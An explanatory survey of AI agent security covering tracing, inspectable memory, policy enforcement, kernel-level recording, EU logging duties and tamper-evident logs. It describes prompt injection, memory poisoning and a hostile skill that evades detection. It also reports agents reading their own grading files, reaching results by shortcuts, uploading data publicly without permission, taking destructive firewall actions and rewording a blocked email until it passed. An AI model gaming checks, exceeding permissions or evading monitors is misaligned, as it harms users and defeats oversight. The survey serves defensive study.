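# Observable actions, inspectable memory and explicit trust boundaries in AI agent security

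## What an AI agent consists of and where outsiders can influence it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email, run a program or move money. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model, executes its tool calls and usually records the run. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and some pass parts of their work to other agents. OpenClaw, an assistant that people instruct through chat apps, has third-party plugins and a lasting memory, and can administer the computer it runs on.

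Agents act with real permissions on text that strangers may have written, which causes many of the security problems specific to them. Three requirements recur in guidance on securing agents. People other than the agent's maker should be able to reconstruct what it did. Someone should be able to read its stored memory, trace an entry to its source and correct it. Code outside the model should enforce which data and parties may direct the agent's actions.

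### One task, step by step

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes free security guidance for software developers. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, part of a draft standard for agents, uses the running example of a payments agent with access to a spreadsheet of bank accounts. A user asks for Acme Corp's account number. The agent looks in its memory and in the spreadsheet, answers, and saves the exchange. Suppose the user also asks the agent to pay an invoice that Acme has sent by email.

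Outsiders can get in before the user has typed anything. When an agent starts, the harness loads the developer's instructions, the settings and any plugins, so whoever wrote a plugin has written part of the agent. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, cite an audit in which about 26% of community-contributed tools had security vulnerabilities of some kind. (That figure counts careless code along with hostile code.)

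The next part is the request, which the user writes and the deployer (the organisation that runs the agent) can read. An agent can also start without a user. OWASP lists an incoming email as a possible trigger, in which case a stranger may write the opening message.

The harness now assembles the context, which is everything the model will read before it produces its next piece of text. For the payments agent, this means the developer's instructions, a description of each tool, the user's request, whatever the harness fetched from memory, some rows of the spreadsheet and the text of the invoice. The people who can write to the context therefore include anyone who can edit the spreadsheet, anyone who used the agent earlier and left something in its memory, and anyone who can send an email that passes for Acme's. The deployer can see the whole context, though *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan,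 Ezell et al., 2024) notes that a deployer may choose not to store it, out of respect for users' privacy. The user usually sees much less, often only the request and the reply.

The model uses the context to produce a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Here it names the payment function and fills in an amount and an account number, but no money has moved yet. The model's developers influenced this call much earlier through alignment training, which is meant to make the model itself follow its developers' and users' intentions and refuse harmful requests. Everyone who wrote to the context also influences the call, at the time the model produces it.

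A harness without checks runs whatever the model proposes. A safer one has a policy enforcement point, which is code outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action. In Microsoft's specification for such checks, just before a tool call, the harness sends a policy engine the call's arguments, the session's history (earlier calls and approvals) and the tool's security labels, and the engine returns a verdict. A label is a tag on data that shows how far to trust its source and who may see it. These inputs also include a separate field for classifier results. A guardrail is a classifier or filter that judges inputs, outputs or actions, and it can be wrong. A payment cap written in code, by contrast, gives the same verdict however persuasive the invoice is.

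Once the harness sends the payment order, the bank receives only the order, not the context behind it. The bank is also a second writer, meaning a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Comparing that record with the deployer's can expose gaps or alterations in the deployer's record.

The bank's answer goes back into the context, and the model reads it before producing the next call. This is fairly harmless when the answer comes from a bank, but a web search returns a page that anyone may have written, and each turn of the loop can bring in more text from strangers.

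Finally, the harness saves a note, for example one recording Acme's account number. The context disappears after the run, whereas an agent stores persistent memory and retrieves it in later sessions. An individual draft at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, likewise describes the context as a temporary selection, with the lasting record kept elsewhere. The model usually composes the note, but from a context to which all the people above have contributed. The agent can then retrieve the note in future sessions, including other users' sessions if the deployment shares one store. An outsider who gets one false sentence saved can therefore affect work that starts weeks later. This is memory poisoning, which means getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. In a demonstration by Deng and colleagues, a planted rule made OpenClaw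 keep refusing harmless requests in later sessions.

Memory can also be wrong without an attacker, as OWASP's example happens to show. The payments agent's memory holds an earlier exchange that gives 000456789123 as Continental Bank's account number. In the spreadsheet, that number belongs to Initech, a firm that banks at Continental. OWASP does not mention the discrepancy, so it is probably a mistake by whoever wrote the example. Provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of data and the steps that produced it, would help a reader of that entry, but the entry contains only a question and an answer. When the agent tells its user Acme's number, its reply cites the spreadsheet by name, but the copy saved to memory omits the citation.

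The trace is the ordered record of the model calls, tool calls, memory accesses and messages in one run. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. In this example, the invoice crosses one when it enters the context, the payment order crosses one on its way to the bank, and the note crosses one when a later session reads it.

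### Why the model has no trust boundary inside it

The harness can record where each part of the context came from, but the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and computes a likely next token. Developers can mark where an invoice begins and ends, and train the model to give the user's words more weight than the invoice's. But the marks are also text, and training only shifts probabilities, so nothing in the model guarantees that it won't follow instructions in the invoice.

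This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides text in a CV asking for approval, and the model may treat that text as part of its instructions. An attacker could influence the payments agent in the same way through an invoice.

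The fault has a long history outside AI. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. A redesign in the 1980s prevented this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command.

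David C argues that language models have no such cure, because there is no separate channel to move the instructions to, and that there is "a good chance" they will never get one. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), describes the same mechanism under the name "instruction boundary collapse" and also concludes that the weakness may be permanent. It cites David C's post for that conclusion, though, so the two do not count as independent support. The argument about the mechanism seems solid for current models, but the forecast that the weakness may be permanent is a judgement.

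He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in his phrase, "inherently confusable", so the designer should plan for it to be tricked and limit the damage.

Separating instructions from data would not prevent every failure either. An invoice with a false account number contains no instructions, and the agent may pay it while doing exactly what its user asked. Xu and colleagues treat this as a separate failure, in which an adversary manipulates the evidence rather than the instructions. Rules that track where each piece of data came from can address both problems, since they can stop an account number in a stranger's email from reaching the payment function.

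### The three requirements and a test for each

The first test of an agent system is whether someone who did not build it can reconstruct an action from its record. If a firm's payment went astray, for example, its auditor would need to learn what the agent paid, at whose request, after reading which texts and with whose approval. The system fails if the auditor has to run the agent again and hope it does the same thing. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a company agent that reads customer records and sends an email, after which the recipient complains that it disclosed too much. The company then needs to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues think most agent systems deployed today cannot support confident answers to these questions.

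The second test is whether someone can trace the same bad payment back to the memory entry behind it, see who or what put the entry there, remove it, and confirm that later sessions no longer use it. That confirmation is easy to overlook, but it is needed because the agent may have copied the false number into a summary, which remains after the original is deleted. A memory store that people can read but not trace passes half of this test, so in practice a cautious operator has to wipe all of it.

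For the third, the test is whether code outside the model decides if a call may happen, even when an outsider has completely manipulated the model and it proposes the most damaging call it can. An instruction in the prompt never to pay more than 1,000 euros fails because only the model applies it. A limit in the payment function passes, as does a human approval step that the harness enforces and the model cannot skip. According to David C, an injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

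This test also covers accidents. Deng and colleagues show a case in which OpenClaw was asked for a basic inspection of a system's security and ended up changing firewall rules, stopping services and making the machine unreachable. No attacker was involved, and each tool call looked reasonable given the one before.

An agent can pass one test and fail the others. If it keeps full logs but has no limits, a payment will be well documented, but nobody can stop it. Strict limits block large thefts, but if the logs are poor, nobody can explain the small ones that still get through.

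### Observability, monitoring and auditability

People often use "observability", "monitoring" and "auditability" interchangeably, but the differences matter when somebody claims to have met the first requirement, observable actions. Observability is the degree to which people can work out what a system did from the data it emits. Monitoring is watching that data as it arrives and reacting to it. Auditability is a stronger property that requires enough trustworthy evidence to survive for people to check a system's actions against a stated policy and assign responsibility.

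Monitoring does not require a stored record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app whose filter can delete harmful messages immediately without the app storing the chats. They report that some cloud providers already offered language models without logging while still monitoring for abuse in real time. Such monitoring might stop a suspicious payment, but it would be of little use to an auditor a month later.

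Even good observability can fall short of auditability. Nian and colleagues describe a dashboard that shows prompts and tool names but omits approvals and the caller's identity, and does not protect its records against later changes. An engineer can debug with these records, but a customer in a dispute with the deployer has no reason to accept them, since the deployer could have edited them. Nian and colleagues have a stake in this argument because they build auditing tools and draw their evidence from them, but the distinction does not depend on their measurements.

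### Who has set such requirements

In early 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks, Chan and colleagues asked for visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They examined three kinds of measure: identifiers that show other parties an agent is involved, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They were mostly concerned with regulation and accountability, and did not urge anyone to adopt the measures immediately, partly because detailed logs of an agent's work can amount to surveillance of its user.

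OWASP's *Trustworthy Agents*, a statement of principles for its Agent Observability Standard, requires agents to be "instrumentable, traceable, and inspectable". Instrumentable means that outside code can hook into a run and change its course. The hooks sit at the steps described above (the trigger, the user's message, retrieval from memory, the tool call and its result, the write to memory, the reply), and at each one a policy can allow, deny or modify what passes. Traceable means that people can follow any action back to the reasoning behind it and the original task, even through several agents.

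In OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM*, "inspect" means keeping an up-to-date inventory of the agent's tools, models, capabilities and dependencies, called a "bill of materials". This inventory is useful, but it doesn't make the agent's memory readable. The standard does cover memory through two hooks, one before a write and one after a retrieval. It lists no hook for finding or deleting an entry already in the store, so an agent could implement every hook and still lack inspectable memory.

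It is also a draft. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* carries the notice "work in progress", and it disagrees with the list of hooks about whether a policy may rewrite retrieved knowledge or only block it. A closely related project, the Agent Control Standard, appeared in May 2026 under the coordination of staff at Zenity, a company that sells agent security, and by September OWASP (2026) had announced its donation to the organisation's generative AI project. It keeps the same three properties and puts more stress on enforcement while the agent runs. (Microsoft's specification is a separate effort with the same initials.)

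Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets similar expectations for its customers in its *Design principles* for agents. It calls for one trace that covers reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and handoffs between agents, which it distinguishes from ordinary infrastructure monitoring. It also calls for "explicit contracts", which turn limits previously written in a prompt into interfaces that code can enforce. These two principles correspond fairly well to the first and third requirements. The principles mention memory only as something to trace and don't cover correcting it.

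## Recording what an agent did

To investigate a misdirected payment, an auditor needs a record that shows which run each step belonged to, what started the step and what came before it. Web companies developed distributed tracing to keep such records when a single click could start work on dozens of machines. The method is now also used for agents.

### Spans, parent links and tool-call records

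A trace consists of spans, each of which records one piece of work, such as a model call or a tool call. A span has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and identifiers for itself, the whole trace and its parent, which is the span that started it. In the payments agent's run, the top span covers the whole task. The spans below it cover the memory lookup, the read from the spreadsheet, the model call that proposed the payment and the tool call that made it. The request to the bank is a child of that tool call.

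To reconstruct a run, the auditor collects every span with the same trace identifier, takes the one without a parent as the root, attaches each of the others to its parent, and sorts them by start time. The parent links matter most when work runs in parallel, since two payments may start in the same second and timestamps alone wouldn't show which one led to a given bank request. If a span is missing, its children still hold its identifier, so the auditor can tell where the gap is, but this doesn't reveal missing spans that had no children.

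OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names, has fields for a tool's name and type and for each call's identifier, arguments and result. The model's request and the message that returns the result share the call identifier, so an auditor can match what the model proposed with what the function received. If the arguments differ, the fault lies in the code between the model and the function. The result field applies only to calls that succeed. When a call fails, Honeycomb, a company that sells software for viewing traces, advises developers to copy the call's error status to the parent span, the record of the enclosing operation, which makes the failure easier to find from the top of the trace.

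Parent links don't show which data a step used. The model call that proposed the payment took the whole context as input, and the tree doesn't show that the account number came from the invoice rather than the spreadsheet. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports the outcome. A false memory entry, for instance, can cause an action without supporting it. Ordinary spans record only what happened, so an auditor has to infer the influences and the evidence from the recorded text.

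The tree also tends to break where one company's systems end. A span gets the right trace identifier only if the calling program passes it on and the receiving program records it, and a bank will normally file the payment under its own number. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Several organisations hold the data about such a run and don't share it. Nian and colleagues add that people copy agents' output into reports and support tickets, which removes the identifiers, and they list joint audits by parties that each hold part of the trace as an unsolved problem. A deployer can at least save the bank's payment reference with the tool result, so somebody can match the two records later.

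### The state of the OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies formats and libraries for tracing. Its semantic conventions standardize field names so one company's software can read traces from another's. The conventions for generative AI cover operations such as invoking an agent, calling a model, retrieving documents and executing a tool.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording agent activity are usable but unfinished. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, reported the same status in May 2026. Greptime also lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider and a requirement that a tool call's span include the tool's name. OpenTelemetry has since moved the AI conventions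 to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). TrueFoundry, which sells infrastructure for AI applications, describes that repository as still in development and advises teams to adopt the conventions while tracking versions.

Frequent changes to tracing conventions make auditing harder. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tracing software not to switch to newer conventions by default, which avoids breaking their customers' dashboards. As a result, two parts of one agent system can use different names for the same field, and a search for one name will miss records under the other.

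A bigger issue is that the default settings leave out the messages sent to the model and the developer's instructions, which are optional to record under the conventions. According to the field list, messages are likely to contain personal data, and tool arguments and results may be sensitive. The default is reasonable for privacy, but without those texts, a trace of the payments agent would show only that the agent called a model, when it did so, and how many tokens it used, not the wording of the invoice. A deployer has to decide before a run whether to record that wording, because recording can't be turned on afterwards.

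Storing everything gets expensive, partly because each model call receives the chat history so far. A log that keeps the full input of every call therefore stores the early messages repeatedly. If a run has n calls and each adds k tokens, the log holds k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens of input. With 100 calls and 1,000 tokens each, the log holds about 5 million tokens for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A system can instead store each message once and refer to it, but this makes searching harder. According to Greptime, an earlier design with a separate event for each message was painful to query.

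Srikumar and Nguyen think that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for their bank, though they give no figures. They recommend detailed logs for risky agents and lighter ones for agents such as a meeting summariser. They also cite network monitoring, where operators may record one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for spotting trends, but a customer who disputes a payment needs the record of that payment. It seems better to record every action with outside effects and save space by logging less of the reasoning text and fewer harmless reads.

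### Recording inside the harness

AgentTrace (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a useful example of a logging schema, is a Python package that runs inside the agent's own program. It wraps each public method of the agent. Before a method runs, the wrapper writes a "start" event with the method's name, a summary of its arguments and the time. When the method returns, the wrapper writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the error on, so that the agent behaves as it would have without logging.

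AlSayyad and colleagues call these events the operational surface. A cognitive surface holds prompts, replies and any reasoning that the software can identify by its markers. A contextual surface holds requests to websites, databases and files. OpenTelemetry's libraries capture these requests by modifying common Python packages while the program runs. Every event has the same outer fields: a unique identifier, the surface, the trace and span identifiers, a timestamp and the body.

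This schema has some weak points for an audit. The outer fields include no parent identifier, so someone with only the local log files would have to infer the nesting from the times, although the exported OpenTelemetry spans preserve it. A summary of a payment's arguments may leave out the account number. AlSayyad and colleagues also chose not to let a logging failure stop the agent, which suits debugging but allows a payment to go through unrecorded. They report no measurements, so their claim of low overhead remains untested, and Wang and colleagues class the work as an unrefereed workshop poster.

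The harness is the best place to record prompts, replies and approvals, since it handles all of them, but it is a poor place to record what other programs do. When an agent runs a helper script, the trace contains only the command and whatever the script printed. It omits the files the script opened and the hosts it contacted, because the script runs in a separate child process that nobody has instrumented. Some model providers return the model's reasoning only in encrypted form, so even the harness records actions without readable reasons for them.

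### Recording at a gateway

A gateway is software that tool calls pass through before reaching the tools. It can keep the same kind of record for agents built in different ways, and because it holds each call before it runs, it can also serve as the policy enforcement point. Nian and colleagues describe their own gateway, Aegis, which works with 14 agent frameworks and records each call's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision.

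The Aegis check took a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and 99% of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so delay is not a serious argument against such checks. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack result is weak evidence of how well Aegis would stop attackers who know how the filter works.

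A gateway record normally lacks the context behind a call, so it would show the payment but not the invoice. A shell command counts as one call no matter how many programs it starts. Traffic that bypasses the gateway, such as a connection a script opens itself, doesn't appear. Aegis also records which agent made a call more reliably than it records the chain of agents and people who asked for it.

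### Recording in the operating system kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs open files, start other programs and connect to hosts by making requests to it, known as system calls. A recorder at this level therefore covers child processes, even those with no logging of their own.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the kernel to follow an agent's influence through files. It marks the agent's process and spreads the mark by fixed rules. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it. A marked process marks any file it writes to, and a process that reads a marked file becomes marked. When a marked child process ends, its parent also becomes marked, even if the parent never used the child's output. This last rule creates false links, which Cui and colleagues accept to avoid losing track of short-lived processes.

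In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring program later read the file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tracing tool for AI applications, recorded the agent's part, but its trace ended at the file because files don't carry trace identifiers to unrelated programs. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of its two versions on each of two types of processor.

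Cui and colleagues wrote the task to produce the chain they then looked for, so the 120 successes show that the rules work reliably but don't measure how much of a real agent's activity they would capture. Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% on an artificial load of file and process operations. The lowest figure has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it can't be told apart from zero. The software doesn't yet follow data through pipes between programs, memory-mapped files or network connections, and the marks on files disappear when the machine restarts.

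In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) tested kernel recording on more varied work. They ran agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded the system calls and network traffic of each agent and every process it started. They then reduced each run to the commands it executed, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each.

The similarity between two runs is calculated from proportions, such as the share of a run's requests that went to each host. For hosts, it is the sum of the smaller of the two proportions for each host, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one run sends 10 requests to one host and 2 to another, and a second run sends them 20 and 4, the proportions are equal and the similarity is 1. If the second run had split its requests evenly, the similarity would be 0.5. The same calculation is done for commands and files, and the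 overall similarity is the average of the results.

Three models attempted 77 tasks three times each in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. In 92.2% of comparisons, sets of runs of the same task were more similar than sets that included runs of another task. This was an easy test because Bühler and colleagues chose the other task for having the least similar instructions. The result shows that the summaries carry some information about the task, but not that they would reveal a small deviation within a task.

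In a second experiment, which bears more directly on auditing, Bühler and colleagues took the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's own tests. Two of the researchers inspected each report by hand and found behavior that the tests had not revealed. In 16 of the 88 combinations (18%), the agent had done things unrelated to the task. In 6 (7%), all with the same model, it had read the files used to grade it. In 15 (17%), it had reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied with the task, and in two of those 15 it had run the scripted solution that comes with the task instead of computing the result itself.

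The 18% depends on what counts as unrelated. One flagged run had searched the web for titles while checking a bibliography, which many people would consider part of the task. The grading files are a clearer case. Bühler and colleagues cite another, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent that already had the correct data uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without permission, just to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. A check of the final answer would miss the upload, but a list of contacted hosts would include the site.

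Bühler and colleagues tested attacks delivered through skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task. They chose one hostile skill from each of five categories and ran each five times, along with 25 control runs without the hostile instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 hostile runs, and fixed rules over system calls detected 14 of those. The rules raised no false alerts in the other 32 runs. All four misses came from the single backdoor case. In that case, the agent changed a setting inside the folder where it was allowed to write, and the change would have done harm only later. The change passed through the kernel like any other, but no rule forbade it. Because each category had only one case, the 78% detection rate mostly reflects which cases they picked.

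The paper also reports no significant slowdown from monitoring, but this is weak evidence that there was none. It compared ten runs with monitoring and ten without on each of 12 tasks, and the monitored runs had the lower median time on 8 of them. Monitoring can't speed an agent up, so the variation between runs must have been larger than the effect. By the paper's own calculation, detecting differences of the size observed would take between 30 and 18,200 runs per condition.

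For the payments agent, kernel recording would add less than these tests suggest. It would show an encrypted connection to the bank but not the amount or payee, which a gateway captures easily. Kernel recording also doesn't cover tools that run on someone else's machine. It is most useful for agents that run code or shell commands, where one line in the harness's trace can correspond to thousands of system calls.

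### Five dimensions of an auditable record

To judge whether a record is good enough for an audit, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach: this action, in this context, complied with or violated this policy, this party was responsible, and the evidence is sound. They derive one dimension of auditability from each part of the verdict and give each dimension two metrics.

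| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record; average share of the necessary fields present for them |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases on record; total size of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it complied? | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the point at which someone can determine it |
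| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection on a four-step scale from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify the record |

Pairing the metrics helps prevent a high score on one from hiding a gap in the log. A log that records every payment only as "payment function called" gets full marks for coverage and almost none for fields. A log that covers 90% of a run's phases may lack one short step or a thousand. A run counts as auditable when seven of the ten metrics reach thresholds that the deployer sets. The other three metrics (delay, chain length and verification time) describe how convenient an audit is, not whether it is possible. Nian and colleagues give no advice on where to set the thresholds,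 so two companies could apply the definition to identical logs and disagree about whether a run is auditable.

They illustrate lifecycle coverage with the company agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The agent first tried to send a different email, but a policy check blocked it. The agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. The log contains only the query and the sent email, so it omits the three steps that matter: the blocked attempt, the new attempt and the approval.

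Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or reworded a forbidden one until it passed. Recording the block and the approval would help, but the auditor would also need both drafts, to see whether the change removed the problem or disguised it, and a record of what the approver saw. Someone who approved the second draft without knowing about the first may have misunderstood what they were approving. If the log has no approval entry, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the email or the approval wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open.

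The same example illustrates their proposition about missing fields. To check the policy that every customer email needs prior approval, an auditor needs the field that records approvals. If none of the relevant steps has that field, the policy is undecidable from the record, meaning that the auditor can conclude neither "comply" nor "violate". Adding more events without the field would not change this. The proof is that deciding a policy requires all of its required fields, and one of them is missing from every relevant step.

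Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the definition of a required field. It can also be too strict. If a policy requires approval only for payments above 1,000 euros, the amount alone shows that a 50-euro payment complies. Still, a deployer should write the policies first and derive the log's fields from them. OpenTelemetry's list of AI fields has none for a human approval or a policy verdict, so a deployer who relies on that list alone could not check the email policy, though developers can add their own fields.

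The proposition covers only structural policies, which a program can check mechanically. The recipient in the example complained that the email disclosed too much, which no field in the record can establish. A good record would show who approved the email and under which rule, but a person would still have to judge the content.

### How far current systems fall short

To show that current systems fall short, Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects with their own analysis tool, which reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Of the 617, 64% concern functions that accept the model's input without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a project that neglects such basics is unlikely to keep sound audit records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the findings are security flaws rather than missing log fields.

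The count of 617 findings across the six projects may be inflated. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, it automatically classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw intentionally gives plugins wide privileges. That reason may not apply to the six projects, but only 134 of their findings are in the tool's highest confidence tier.

They also tested whether anything can replace a missing log. Their method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its accuracy in identifying agents fell to between 22% and 24%, which is a weak basis for assigning blame, although other methods reached only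 0% to 4%.

The method also requires agents to use the keys from the start. It recovers who wrote a text, but not which tools ran or who approved them. Nian and colleagues say it is no substitute for good logging, and they have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that scores CVs would usually fall under these rules, while one that only pays a company's invoices probably would not.

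Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't specify whether other systems must log tool arguments or approvals. A log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 and still not show whether the agent followed the email policy.

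Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that rules of this kind depend on monitoring equipment that most companies don't yet have.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep its automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Each company must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. When a run passes through several firms, each keeps its own part of the record, and neither article requires anyone to combine the parts.

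None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and a year later for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

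The six-month minimum can conflict with data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. An agent's trace may contain customers' names, account numbers and private messages. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and mention redaction and restricted access as possible remedies, but they don't show that the redacted records would still be good enough for an audit. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared trace format to specify from the start what companies log, who may read it and how long they keep it.

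A deployer could keep some parts of a trace longer than others. The tool's name, the time, the approval and the policy verdict take up little space and reveal relatively little about people, so the deployer could keep them for years. The texts that the model read are bulkier and more private, so the deployer could restrict access to them and delete them as soon as the law allows. After deleting them, the deployer could still prove that somebody approved a payment, but not what the agent had read before proposing it.

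## Making the record trustworthy

A deployer can usually edit the traces it keeps, so a customer in a dispute has little reason to trust them. Cryptography can expose such edits with little overhead, but showing that the record was true and complete when the harness wrote it requires a second record that someone else keeps.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain applies the function to each log entry together with the previous fingerprint:

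h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose the payments agent's log has four entries:

- e_1: the user asks the agent to pay Acme's invoice.
- e_2: the agent proposes a payment of 9,000 euros, and a policy check blocks it.
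- e_3: the agent proposes 900 euros instead, and a person approves.
- e_4: the bank accepts the payment of 900 euros.

The log stores h_1 to h_4 next to the entries. If the deployer deletes e_2, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets H(h_1 || e_3) where the log has H(h_2 || e_3), and the fingerprints after that don't match either. Changing the amount in e_3 breaks the chain from h_3 onwards. The deployer could hide either edit by recomputing the fingerprints from that point on, which takes a fraction of a second because H is public. The chain can therefore only expose the deployer's edits if somebody else has a copy of h_4.

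Suppose the harness never writes e_2. It hashes e_1, then e_3, then e_4, and every link is correct. An outsider's copy of the last fingerprint would also match. The log contains an ordinary approved payment but not the earlier attempt at ten times the amount. An invented approval would pass the same checks, because the function hashes whatever text the harness supplies.

### What Merkle trees, signatures and checkpoints add

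To check a chain, an auditor needs all of it. A Merkle tree allows someone to prove that one entry belongs to a log without showing the others. The deployer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For the four entries above, the root is

H( H(H(e_1) || H(e_2)) || H(H(e_3) || H(e_4)) )

To prove that the approval e_3 is in the log, the deployer gives the auditor e_3, the hash of e_4 and the combined hash of e_1 and e_2. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root published earlier. A proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries and only 20 for a log of a million, and the auditor sees the other entries only as hashes.

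A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed some data and that nobody has changed it since. An intruder who can write to the log file but doesn't have the key therefore can't forge a signed record. The signature doesn't show that the contents are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, presents a system that signs and timestamps the record of a whole agent run. The paper acknowledges that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, acknowledge a similar limit in the signed records that their employer, the software company JFrog, proposes for coding agents.

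A checkpoint is a dated copy of the latest fingerprint or root, kept by a party outside the deployer's control. Once it exists, even the key holder can't rewrite entries made before it unnoticed. Checkpoints can also reveal that a deployer has shown two auditors different versions of a log, as long as both auditors compare their version with the same checkpoint.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these layers. It chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100, and hashes each new root together with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch can be detected. It then publishes the resulting hash on a public blockchain as a checkpoint.

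The researchers tested the system by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. Without hashing, every edit went unnoticed. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the last entry because each entry stores the hash of the one before, so nothing covers the final one. The Merkle trees covered that entry too, and the outside checkpoints were needed to expose a log with two versions. These results all follow from the mathematics, so the test mostly confirms that the software has no serious bugs.

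The overhead is small. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the system had to sign a checkpoint. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but only $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. If the agent produces one event per second, entries can go up to 100 seconds without a checkpoint.

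Most deployers don't need a blockchain to make their records trustworthy. Bindschaedler and colleagues think write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper when both sides have agreed to trust it. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party.

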